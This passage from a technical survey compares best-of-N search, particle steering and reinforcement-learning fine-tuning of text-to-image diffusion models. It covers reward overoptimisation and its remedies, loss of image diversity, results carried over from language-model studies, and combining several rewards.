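| Hong and colleagues | training on different rewards | no | no |
| Zhai and colleagues | two noise optimisers | no | no |
| Ma and colleagues | best-of-96 with different pickers | no | yes, about 3.6 nats |

Only the test with limited queries compares steering with fine-tuning at nearly equal reward. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, each individual picker chose among 96 images, so the best-of-N formula gives them all the same divergence. The differences between those rows therefore come from which images each picker ranks highest. The formula is only approximate for the combined picker, because its rankings can tie.

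The two families are hard to compare at equal divergence. For a fine-tuned model, summing the divergence over the denoising steps gives only an upper limit on the divergence between finished images. For an image made by noise optimisation, the divergence has no simple formula. A useful experiment would be to fine-tune a model until its divergence reached 1.84 nats, run best-of-16 on the base model with the same reward, and have people judge both sets of images.

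### Remedies

Stopping early is the simplest remedy in both families. In training, this means choosing a checkpoint from before the collapse, and in search it means using a smaller $N$ or fewer gradient steps. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* notes that this leaves the causes of reward hacking in place. The developer also needs an independent measure to decide when to stop, since the reward itself keeps rising. Kim and colleagues stopped AlignProp before it collapsed and still found low held-out scores.

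GARDO is meant to keep the benefit of the KL penalty without slowing learning. According to Liu and colleagues, it concentrates the penalty on images whose rewards are uncertain, where a generator is most likely to exploit a scorer's errors. It also updates the reference model during training, so the penalty doesn't permanently tie the generator to the original base model. With DiffusionNFT, it reached a GenEval score of 0.95 in 400 steps without lowering the held-out scores.

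Combining rewards helps when they have different weaknesses. Ma and colleagues ranked the candidate images with each of three pickers and chose the image with the best average rank. This method received the highest grade from Gemini. On T2I-CompBench, however, ImageReward alone did better than the combination in every category, because the aesthetic score was a poor guide to correctness and worsened the combined ranking. When Hong and colleagues added the detector to HPS in training, the 7-billion-parameter model's WISE score rose from 0.451 to 0.516, but the images still had artifacts because neither reward penalised them.

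Hong and colleagues therefore built a reward for that gap. ArtifactReward is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. Using about 200 labelled examples, an automatic procedure rewrote the question repeatedly until the answers separated clean images from flawed ones, without retraining the vision-language model. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. The table shows the WISE results when they added it to the training of the 7-billion-parameter model.

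| Training reward | Realism, without / with ArtifactReward | Overall, without / with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.47 / 0.66 | 0.451 / 0.488 |
| Detector | 0.52 / 0.63 | 0.469 / 0.494 |
| Match with the prompt | 0.58 / 0.64 | 0.485 / 0.512 |
| HPS and detector | 0.57 / 0.65 | 0.516 / 0.523 |

Beauty scores fell in three of the four runs, probably because the images became less saturated. Asking the same question could help with best-of-N selection, where the answers would only be needed to rule out flawed candidates.

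Particle methods can counter overoptimisation with tempering, which needs no extra images or scorers. For noise search, Ma and colleagues suggest the zeroth-order version as a precaution because it stays near the current best noise. It gave little protection on DrawBench. With the aesthetic picker, it lowered the aesthetic score from 6.38 to 6.33 and the Gemini grade slightly, while CLIPScore stayed at 0.69.

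Held-out scorers can reveal overoptimisation if they miss different flaws from the reward, but they don't prevent it. HPSv2 and ImageReward, the held-out scorers in the study by Kim and colleagues, were both trained on human preferences, as PickScore was. Scorers of this kind often miss artifacts, so images with good held-out scores can still have warped limbs, and people still need to look at a sample of them.

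## Which keeps more variety among the images?

Best-of-N can preserve all the variety among a base model's correct images if the picker checks only for correctness. Reinforcement learning reduced that variety by about 30% in the test that best isolates this effect. Best-of-N's advantage shrinks when the picker scores beauty or style, because the picker then keeps choosing the same kind of picture. Particle methods lose variety among the candidates within each run.

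"Diversity" can refer to three different things:

- Variety within a prompt is how much the images for one prompt differ from seed to seed.
- Variety across prompts is low when a model has a house style, such as a pale background behind every subject.
- Variety within a search is how much the candidates in one run differ. Near-copies add computation but little choice.

### Measuring variety

The simplest measure of variety is the average distance between pairs of images. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers that describes its content, and the distance between two lists shows how different the images are. Distances are comparable only if they come from the same encoder. Common encoders are DINOv2, CLIP and DreamSim, which combines several encoders and was tuned to human judgments of similarity.

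The Vendi score estimates how many clearly different images a set contains. It uses a table of the similarities between all $n$ images, scaled so that its eigenvalues $p_i$ add up to 1:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The score ranges from 1, when all 32 images are identical, to 32, when they have nothing in common. It is 2 when the images form two equally large groups, with identical images within each group and nothing in common between the groups.

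Recall is the share of the base model's images that have a close match among the new model's images. For particle methods, researchers can also count lineages, the starting noises that still have at least one descendant.

### The loss built into the target

Part of the loss of variety is unavoidable, because a stronger tilt leaves fewer acceptable images. The size of the loss also depends on the reward. If the reward is 0 or 1, as in the earlier worked example, the tilted distribution keeps the base model's mix of correct images, whereas a graded reward such as PickScore makes it favour some correct images over others.

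Sampling at random from only the best share $q$ of the base model's images gives a KL divergence of $-\ln q$ from the base model. Best-of-16 with a graded scorer has a divergence of 1.84 nats, the same as discarding the worst 84% of the base model's images.

A 0-or-1 reward can test whether a method itself reduces variety. The target distribution for such a reward preserves the variety among correct images, so any loss of that variety comes from the method.

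### What reinforcement learning removes

Zhang and Liu compared the variety of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after Flow-GRPO. They generated eight images for each of 200 prompts, using the same seeds for both models, and measured the DINOv2 distances among each prompt's images. They then repeated the measurement using only correct images, for the 127 prompts where both models produced at least three. The base model's distance comes first in each pair.

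| Skill | All images | Correct images only | Prompts with enough correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.30 / 0.23 | 0.30 / 0.24 | 49 |
| Two objects | 0.38 / 0.24 | 0.39 / 0.25 | 20 |
| Counting | 0.31 / 0.20 | 0.34 / 0.20 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.31 / 0.24 | 0.30 / 0.22 | 9 |
| Position | 0.39 / 0.22 | 0.29 / 0.20 | 7 |
| Attribute binding | 0.39 / 0.26 | 0.38 / 0.27 | 34 |
| All prompts | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.34 / 0.24 | 127 |

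Removing failed images, which are varied, explains little of the drop in variety, except perhaps on position prompts, of which only seven qualified. Every correct image earns the same GenEval reward, so the tilted distribution would have kept the distance among correct images at about 0.34, but training reduced it to 0.24.

Bhatnagar found a similar loss with the same two models. The base model's 32 images for a prompt counted as 4.3 clearly different ones, and the fine-tuned model's counted as 3.1, a drop of 28%. The fine-tuned model's correct images were also more alike.

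Zhang and Liu attribute the loss of variety to how the network responds to noise. Similar starting noises produce similar velocities, so an update that makes one successful denoising path more likely also bends nearby paths towards the same image. As sharpening leads more seeds to the successful images, the images those seeds used to produce disappear. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that the KL penalty can't easily reverse this. Training computes the penalty only on images that the current model makes, so once the model stops making some kind of image, the penalty doesn't push it to start again.

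The Flow-GRPO model trained without the penalty also developed a uniform style. In the examples Zhang and Liu show, its images all have the same pale background, and different seeds give nearly the same composition. This can reduce accuracy too, and generating more images doesn't help when every seed leads to the same wrong composition. For "a cow and a horse", the base model was right 9 times out of 32, the regular Flow-GRPO model 30 times, and the model trained without the penalty 3 times.

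### Preference rewards and a remedy

The collapse is stronger when the reward is a preference score. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with GRPO, the group-comparison algorithm behind Flow-GRPO, and with several methods meant to preserve variety. They then generated 40 images for each of 40 prompts. The table shows the average squared DreamSim and CLIP distances, and the reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

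| Method | DreamSim distance | CLIP distance | Recall | Vendi score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.647 | 0.213 | 1.00 | 72.7 | 0.17 |
| CADS (no training) | 0.687 | 0.226 | 0.70 | 75.7 | 0.16 |
| GRPO | 0.376 | 0.097 | 0.07 | 36.2 | 0.74 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.401 | 0.109 | 0.08 | 39.1 | 0.74 |
| GARDO | 0.444 | 0.118 | 0.14 | 43.1 | 0.85 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.440 | 0.114 | 0.13 | 42.6 | 0.86 |
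| DRIFT | 0.469 | 0.124 | 0.17 | 44.0 | 0.91 |

GRPO reduced the DreamSim distance by 42%, and by 49% in a parallel experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The base model's Vendi score is above 40, the number of images per prompt, so the score must pool images from different prompts. It therefore reflects variety both within and across prompts.

The KL penalty helped little here, probably because its weight was only 0.001, compared with 0.04 for the regular Flow-GRPO model. If the training reward also ran from 0 to 1, the target distribution divides an image's odds relative to another image by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, when it scores 0.01 lower. Much of this collapse may therefore come from the target distribution itself.

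DRIFT, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, changes GRPO in three ways:

1. It generates twice as many images per prompt as it needs and trains on a cluster of similar ones. This removes outliers whose extreme rewards would otherwise dominate the update.
2. It adds random noise to the encoded prompt during training, with more noise early in denoising, when the layout forms.
3. It gives each image a bonus for differing from the rest of its group. With $E$ as the DreamSim encoder and $G$ as the group size, the bonus is

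$$d(x_i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \lVert E(x_i) - E(x_j)\rVert^2$$

In a direct test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, training on a cluster of similar images preserved more variety than training on all the candidates. Training on all 16 gave a DreamSim distance of 0.468 and a reward of 0.54, while training on a cluster of eight gave 0.582 and 0.73. Generating and comparing the extra candidates made training take 28% longer.

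The bonus needs a cap, because otherwise the model can get a high bonus by generating odd, low-quality images. The bonus also changes which model is optimal, because it rewards unusual images. Liu and colleagues present a proof that the optimal model stays the same, but this kind of proof requires the bonus to cancel out by the end of denoising, and here the bonus still applies to the finished image.

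DRIFT reached a higher reward than the other methods in the table and kept more variety than the other trained models. Its DreamSim result overstates this variety because training used the same encoder. By CLIP distance, DRIFT regained only about a quarter of the variety that GRPO had lost, and 83% of the base model's images still had no close match among DRIFT's.

CADS instead leaves the weights unchanged and adds noise to the encoded prompt during generation. This made the base model's images more varied by three of the four measures but slightly lowered the reward. Adding comparable noise only after reward fine-tuning did not noticeably increase variety, so variety lost in training may be hard to restore this way.

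### What best-of-N keeps

Best-of-N returns one image per run, so its variety shows only across several runs. If the picker reliably separates correct from incorrect images and ranks all correct images equally, each run returns a random correct image. On the 127 prompts in Zhang and Liu's test, two such images would therefore differ by 0.34 on average, compared with 0.24 for correct images from the fine-tuned model.

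Real pickers also have preferences among correct images. Suppose that 10% of the base model's images for a prompt share a certain look, and that the picker scores all of these above the rest. The chance that the winner has this look is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^N$$

which is 34% for best-of-4 and 81% for best-of-16. A larger search then gives less varied results, even though each run starts from new seeds. A yes-or-no question about the prompt should narrow the results less than an aesthetic scorer, though a vision-language model's confidence in "yes" may also favour simple, clear compositions.

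Getting variety also takes more computation with search. A user who wants four pictures to choose from must generate 64 images with four runs of best-of-16, but only four with a fine-tuned model. Keeping the four best images from a single run avoids the extra runs, and the selection step could skip any that look too similar.

### How particle methods lose lineages

FK steering and most similar methods use multinomial resampling, in which each of the $K$ new particles is an independent random draw from the old ones. Chance alone then eliminates many lineages. If all scores are equal, a given particle disappears in one round with probability

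$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^K$$

which is 32% for four particles and approaches 37% for many. FK steering with four particles resamples four times before the final images are ready. Even if the scores carried no information, only about 1.6 of the four original lineages would survive on average. Differences in score make the loss faster.

Fresh noise makes the surviving copies differ, but copies made after the layout has formed usually share that layout. A user who wants the whole final set therefore gets near-duplicates. This does little harm if the user wants only one picture, though the search has fewer distinct images to choose from.

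*VASR* (Shekhar, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reduces the part of this loss that comes from chance. It calculates the average number of copies $m_k$ that each particle should receive, in proportion to its weight and the exponential of its estimated reward. Under multinomial resampling, the actual number of copies has variance $m_k(1 - m_k/K)$, which can be large for a dominant particle.

VASR uses systematic resampling instead. It lays the particles end to end on a line, giving each a segment of length $m_k$, and places $K$ evenly spaced markers on the line, all shifted by one random offset. Each particle gets as many copies as there are markers in its segment. This number is $m_k$ rounded up or down, and its variance is at most 1/4. When all scores are equal, every segment has length 1, so every lineage survives.

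Shekhar and colleagues tested VASR on small images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), giving each method a million function evaluations. Higher diversity scores are better.

| Method | MNIST, single digit | MNIST, even or odd digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FK steering | 0.457 | 0.456 | 0.517 |
| DAS | 0.456 | 0.457 | 0.532 |
| Diffusion Tree Sampling | 0.494 | 0.616 | 0.540 |
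| VASR | 0.495 | 0.616 | 0.541 |

VASR's gain in variety is clear only on the even-or-odd task, where several digits are acceptable and a sampler can lose some of them. On the other two tasks, the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Diffusion Tree Sampling kept as much variety as VASR but was up to 66 times slower, because it builds its tree sequentially.

These results don't extend to text-to-image generation, for which Shekhar and colleagues used a variant called VASR-MAX. It gives the spare copies to the highest-scoring particle, a deliberate trade of variety for one good image. Systematic resampling also can't preserve most lineages when the target itself requires nearly all the copies to go to one particle.

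### Guidance and distillation

A search can find only images that its generator produces, and two common ways to improve single images make those images less varied. One is strong classifier-free guidance, whose effect Bhatnagar measured on 87 prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a correct image.

| Images and picker | $\omega = 1$ | $\omega = 2.5$ | $\omega = 4.5$ | $\omega = 7$ |
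|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 22.1 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 45.3 |
| Best-of-16, vision-language picker | 41.6 | 54.8 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Best-of-32, perfect picker | 59.8 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 75.9 |

The strongest guidance was best for one image, but with 32 images and a perfect picker, a strength of 2.5 did best. It beat 7 by only two prompts, so this result alone is weak evidence. In *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a clearer reversal with the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on GenEval2. A strength of 7 gave the best single images, but 3.5 overtook it after a few samples, and eventually even 1 did. Strong guidance made more prompts reliably correct but also left more prompts with no correct images. Moderate guidance isn't always harmful, since FLUX.1-dev did best at 3.5 for every number of images tested.

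Distillation can also reduce variety. Wang and colleagues compared five step-distilled students with their slower teachers on four benchmarks, using 256 images per prompt. When scored on one image, every student beat its teacher. As the number of images grew, the teacher overtook the student in 16 of the 20 comparisons. On three prompts that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its distilled version both always got right, the teacher's images were 2.5 to 3.4 times as far apart by CLIP distance as the student's. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k images is correct, can't detect this loss, because a model that always draws the same correct picture gets a perfect score.

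The four exceptions all involve LCM-SDXL, which was trained to follow the teacher's denoising path in fewer steps. Wang and colleagues tested whether the training objective matters by distilling FLUX.1-dev into four-step students with different objectives but the same data. The student that learned the teacher's average velocity beat the teacher at every number of images tested and kept its variety. Students trained to match the teacher's distribution of finished images, or to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, lost variety and generally fell behind the teacher at large numbers of images. Distribution matching typically minimises the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, which heavily penalises images the teacher wouldn't make but hardly penalises omitting images it would make. The KL penalty in reward fine-tuning has the same asymmetry.

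Noise search often uses step-distilled models because they are fast, and SANA-Sprint is one of the distilled models whose teachers overtook them. But these comparisons give the teacher and student equal numbers of images. Distilled models often need 10 to 50 times fewer function evaluations per image, so with equal computation a student can try many more seeds and may still find a correct image more often.

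## Do results from language models carry over to image generators?

Researchers have compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning on language models since 2021, and only some of their results carry over to images. Image studies confirm that optimising a flawed reward too far makes results worse, that errors in picking the best sample limit best-of-N, and that a base model can overtake a trained one when both generate many samples. The claim that training only makes existing successes more frequent does not carry over, because training teaches image generators to place objects in positions that the base model almost never draws. No one has tested on images the exact curves relating reward to KL divergence, or the selection methods that guard against picking errors.

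### Best-of-N and training with a learned reward

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, made an early direct comparison of best-of-64 and reinforcement learning. They used human demonstrations to train the language model GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web. They also trained a reward model on human comparisons of answers, and used it for both methods. At the largest model size, people preferred the best-of-64 answer to a single answer from the demonstration-trained model 68% of the time, and preferred the reinforcement learning answer to that same baseline 58% of the time. In the logistic formula for preferences, these rates correspond to reward gains of 0.75 and 0.32.

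Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Best-of-64 uses more computation per question and lets the model visit many more websites before the reward model picks an answer. The reward model was also trained mainly on answers from demonstration-trained and best-of-N models, so reinforcement learning may have exploited its errors more easily. Image generation has no counterpart to visiting more websites, but the other reasons could apply.

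Early image results were similar to those from language models, with best-of-4 beating models trained with DDPO or Diffusion-DPO. Trained models came out ahead once developers trained them on the GenEval check itself. In Bhatnagar's human evaluations, a single Flow-GRPO image was slightly ahead of best-of-16 overall. Both the reward and the training algorithm differ from those in *WebGPT*, so it is unclear which difference matters more.

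The results also differ when the two methods are combined. In *WebGPT*, adding reinforcement learning to best-of-N brought little further benefit, perhaps because training had made the answers less varied and both methods exploited the same reward model. But in Bhatnagar's test, best-of-16 was much more accurate with the Flow-GRPO model than with the base model. Bhatnagar did not use the training reward to pick images, so the picker and the reward were less likely to share errors. Nakano and colleagues also proposed training a model specifically for best-of-N, which Wang and Ying later did for images with QUPO.

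### How the true reward rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as optimisation against an imperfect reward continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

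With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence from the initial model, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{BoN}} - \beta_{\text{BoN}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

The $\alpha$ coefficients describe the initial gain, and the $\beta$ coefficients describe how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. Larger proxy models had smaller $\beta$. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-N and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

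For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-N reaches its peak gold reward of 1.25 at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. With 60,000 samples, the gold reward falls only to about 1.16, because the divergence grows slowly with $N$. These coefficients are illustrative, but Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data for up to 1,000 samples and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

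Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same reward. The divergence of best-of-N grows roughly as $\log N$, whereas that of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty grows roughly as the square of the number of training steps. Some changes to a model increase its divergence without affecting the reward, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimise. When they compared the methods at equal proxy reward, the gold reward curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

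This matters for the image experiment proposed in the overoptimisation section, which would compare a fine-tuned model with best-of-16 at a divergence of 1.84 nats. If images behave like text, the fine-tuned model would still be early in its training at that point, so researchers should also compare the two at equal reward.

The reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that use no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. The formula's prediction error was half that of a quadratic curve. Diffusion-DPO may therefore overoptimise in a similar way, though this result comes only from language models.

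More preference data allows more optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Their theory treats the rewards of possible answers as independent Gaussian draws. The best of $m$ such draws exceeds the average by about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations, and $M$ comparisons can provide information about at most $2M$ answers. Beyond a divergence of about $\log M$, further optimisation can't bring a reliable gain. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies.

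HPSv3 was trained on about 8.5 times as many comparisons as ImageReward. If the law held for images and every comparison were relevant to every prompt, the extra data would raise the achievable gain by only about 9%.

Image studies also show that quality can fall while the reward keeps rising, but they haven't established that the formulas from language models apply. In language models, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping early and gave no better gold reward at the same divergence. In image training, the penalty helped preserve scores that weren't part of the reward, but those studies didn't compare models at equal divergence, so the benefit could also come from slower optimisation.

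### Does the base model catch up?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The reward came from automatic checks of the answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead with 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

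The base models don't seem to have succeeded by lucky guessing. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems that the base model rarely solved. For 24 of the problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. They also found that distillation from a stronger language model raised pass@k at every $k$ they tested. Step distillation of image generators is instead meant to make generation faster, and it often has the opposite effect at large $k$.

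In the language-model tests, all six reinforcement-learning algorithms left a gap of more than 40 points between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256. In Zhang and Liu's tests on GenEval, the gap between one Flow-GRPO image and 32 base images was only about one point. GenEval prompts are easier and the comparison uses fewer attempts, but training still captured most of the improvement available from always picking the best of 32 base images.

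The evidence from other language-model studies is mixed. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that, after reinforcement learning, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead up to $k = 16$, while the lead of a 1.5-billion-parameter model narrowed. Sixteen attempts are too few to rule out a crossover at larger $k$.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, showed that many apparent crossovers are statistically uncertain. Estimates at neighbouring values of $k$ reuse the same answers, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. Yang calculated a confidence band for the whole difference curve and required a clear lead at one $k$ followed by a clear loss at a larger one. Of nine public models tested at common limits on answer length, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one met this standard, and only narrowly;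 it failed after a correction for the number of tests.

The length limit can change the result. A limit of 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cut off 30.6% of one base model's answers but only 12.2% of those from its trained version, DeepScaleR-1.5B. Most cut-off answers count as wrong. The same comparison showed no crossover at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000.

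Yang then ran four trained models and their base models on 1,060 new competition problems, with a 32,000-token limit and 128 attempts per problem. The table counts the problems that only one model in each pair solved. For language models, the number of newly solved problems follows from Yang's counts of lost problems and the difference in pass@128. The last row gives Bhatnagar's image results, with 128 attempts at hard prompts and 32 at the others.

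| Trained model | Problems or prompts | Solved only by the trained model | Solved only by the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 1,060 | 12 | 33 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 1,060 | 11 | 33 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 1,060 | 22 | 14 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 1,060 | 21 | 22 |
| Flow-GRPO | 398 | 20 | 3 |

Only the two smaller language models had a statistically supported crossover. Their losses came from a few problems on which the trained model kept repeating a wrong answer. For example, the base model solved each of two competition problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Removing the 33 lost problems eliminated the crossover for both models.

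The training method matters too. Yang trained the same base model in several ways and tested the results on 3,000 problems with up to 4,096 attempts. Four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model after about 200 attempts and had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems by the end, though only one of these crossovers met the strict standard. A version trained on written solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout. QUPO's results on images also suggest that a different training objective can prevent a crossover.

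Wang and Ying found that the base image model overtook the trained ones on GenEval2 when each model generated many samples per prompt (large $k$), which agrees with Yue and colleagues' results for language models. However, Flow-GRPO training enabled success on position prompts, which contradicts the stronger claim that training only raises the probability of outputs the base model could already produce.

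Yang's work also suggests how to make image comparisons more reliable. With about 1,000 language problems, a test had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a two-point loss. Adding problems helped more than adding attempts at each one. GenEval has only 553 prompts, so a test on it could easily miss a two-point loss. Researchers also need to choose the guidance strength carefully, because it affects how well the base model does with many samples. Image generators don't have the problem of cut-off answers that language models do.

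### When the picker makes mistakes

Pass@k assumes a perfect picker. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed best-of-N with an imperfect one. Their result depends on the picker's typical error and on coverage, which measures how often the base model produces the kind of output the user wants. If $q$ is a distribution of good outputs, the coverage coefficient is

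$$C = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}\right]$$

Suppose $q$ consists of the base model's correct images in their original proportions. If the base model generates a correct image with probability $a$, then $C = 1/a$, so a larger $C$ means worse coverage. $C$ is 1.2 for a prompt with an 84% success rate and 32 for the cup and umbrella prompt, where 4 of 128 images were correct.

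Let $\varepsilon$ be the picker's root-mean-square error on ordinary samples. For rewards between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and logarithms, the average reward of best-of-N falls short of the reward under $q$ by at most about

$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, because the candidates are more likely to include a good one. The second term grows because best-of-N can make a rare, overrated output up to $N$ times as likely. Huang and colleagues proved that performance does decline this way in some cases.

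The $N$ that minimises the bound grows as $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$. With the same picker, the cup and umbrella prompt would need about nine times as many candidates as the easy prompt, and its smallest bound would still be three times as large. Poor coverage helps explain why search does badly on positions.

Huang and colleagues also propose a more cautious way to select an output. Their method discards candidates that score below a calculated threshold, then picks one of the rest at random, with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. A separate setting controls how cautious the method is, so increasing $N$ doesn't weaken the guarantee. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as $N$ increased, while the accuracy of the cautious method did not decline. The method needs only finished outputs and their scores, so developers could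 also try it with image generators.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied language models that write programs until one passes a set of tests. If a share $a$ of the programs for a problem are correct, and the tests pass a share $s$ of the correct ones and $f$ of the wrong ones, an accepted program is correct with probability

$$\frac{a\,s}{a\,s + (1-a)\,f}$$

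More attempts can't raise this limit. With $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.15$, the limit is 86% when half the programs are correct and 41% when a tenth are.

Stroebl and colleagues used a benchmark's original tests to accept programs and a larger set of tests to check whether the accepted programs worked. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. Some of these models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Harder problems needed more attempts and produced more false acceptances. When wrong programs were penalized, the best limit was often fewer than ten attempts.

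The same ceiling applies to a service that generates images until a vision-language model accepts one. Bhatnagar's best-of-N compares a fixed number of images, but errors in picking the best one still limited it, and doubling the number from 16 to 32 barely helped. This confirms that gains diminish, but doesn't show that accuracy eventually falls. SANA 1.5 kept improving up to 2,048 images, probably because the model picking the images had learned the benchmark's rules.

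### What is different about images

A language model's network calculates the probability of every possible next token, so training can make its choices more or less random. Zhang and Liu point out that training can't adjust a flow model's randomness in this way, because developers fix the noise level. This makes it harder for training to deliberately explore new kinds of images. Adding randomness after training seems to help little with either kind of model. Yue and colleagues increased the randomness of their trained language models to match that of the base models, but pass@k improved only slightly. Adding noise to the prompt encoding of fine-tuned image models didn't restore much variety either.

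Written reasoning also lets researchers check a language model's work before the final answer. Yang gave ProRL the beginning of correct solutions to problems it could no longer solve. Even after 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning, it finished with the right answer in only 17% of attempts, so it often returned to the wrong answer late in the solution. An unfinished image shows only a blurred prediction of the result, without any reasoning to check.

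The kind of reward determines which language-model results are most relevant. Yue and colleagues studied answers that a program can check almost exactly. GenEval's checks are similar in principle but less accurate. For generators trained on PickScore or HPS, the experiments by Nakano and Gao are closer precedents because they also used preference models.

Finally, a user can compare sixteen pictures at a glance, but reading sixteen long answers takes many minutes. An image service can show all the candidates and let the user choose, which avoids most picker errors. Bhatnagar's human picks suggest that user choice can make up for the lack of fine-tuning on most prompts, but not on those that specify a position.

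## How do the two handle several rewards at once?

Steering handles several rewards more flexibly, because a user can add a reward or change how much it counts for the next image. Fine-tuning builds one mixture of rewards into the model's weights, but developers can train a separate model for each reward and combine the models during generation. In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaging the outputs of two such models at every denoising step worked almost as well as training a model for the chosen mixture. Averaging the models' weights worked much worse. Steering took more than ten times as long per image and usually improved the rewards less.

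### One target for every mixture

Suppose a user gives two rewards the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, which add up to 1. The tilted distribution for the mixture is

$$p^*(x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{\lambda w_1 r_1(x)}\,e^{\lambda w_2 r_2(x)} \;=\; p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{\lambda\,(w_1 r_1(x) + w_2 r_2(x))}$$

Tilting a model's distribution by one reward and then by another gives the same result as tilting it once by their weighted sum. Best-of-N and particle methods can use that sum as their reward, and the weights can change with every request. One of the tilts can also come from training, so a search with $r_2$ on a model fine-tuned on $r_1$ aims at a weighted sum of both.

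The target can also be written in terms of two fine-tuned models. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the tilted distributions for each reward alone, then

$$p^*(x) \;\propto\; p_1(x)^{w_1}\,p_2(x)^{w_2}$$

In principle, a developer with both models thus has every mixture in between. The difficulty is sampling from this product.

### Why adding guidance terms misses the target

The obvious shortcut is to add the two corrections at each denoising step. But the ideal correction is the gradient of the soft value, and soft values don't add up as rewards do. Take $\lambda = 2$, two rewards that are each 0 or 1, and their plain sum as the combined reward. Now compare two noisy images:

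- An "either-or" image has an even chance of satisfying only $r_1$ or only $r_2$. The sum is always 1, so the soft value is 1.
- An "all-or-nothing" image has an even chance of satisfying both rewards or neither. The sum is 2 or 0, and the soft value is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(\tfrac{1}{2}e^4 + \tfrac{1}{2}) \approx 1.66$.

Each reward has an even chance of being earned in both cases, so its soft value is 0.72. The two soft values sum to 1.43 both times, so the added corrections don't favour the all-or-nothing image, although the target does. The error is negligible when $\lambda$ is small, because soft values are then close to expected rewards, which can be added exactly.

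Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, showed how to repair this with particles. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the two models' distributions over noisy images at some noise level. The sampler moves each particle by the weighted average of the two models' directions, as in the shortcut, but also changes the logarithm of the particle's weight by

$$-\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\,w_1 w_2\,\big\lVert \nabla \log q_1(x_t) - \nabla \log q_2(x_t) \big\rVert^2\,|\Delta t|$$

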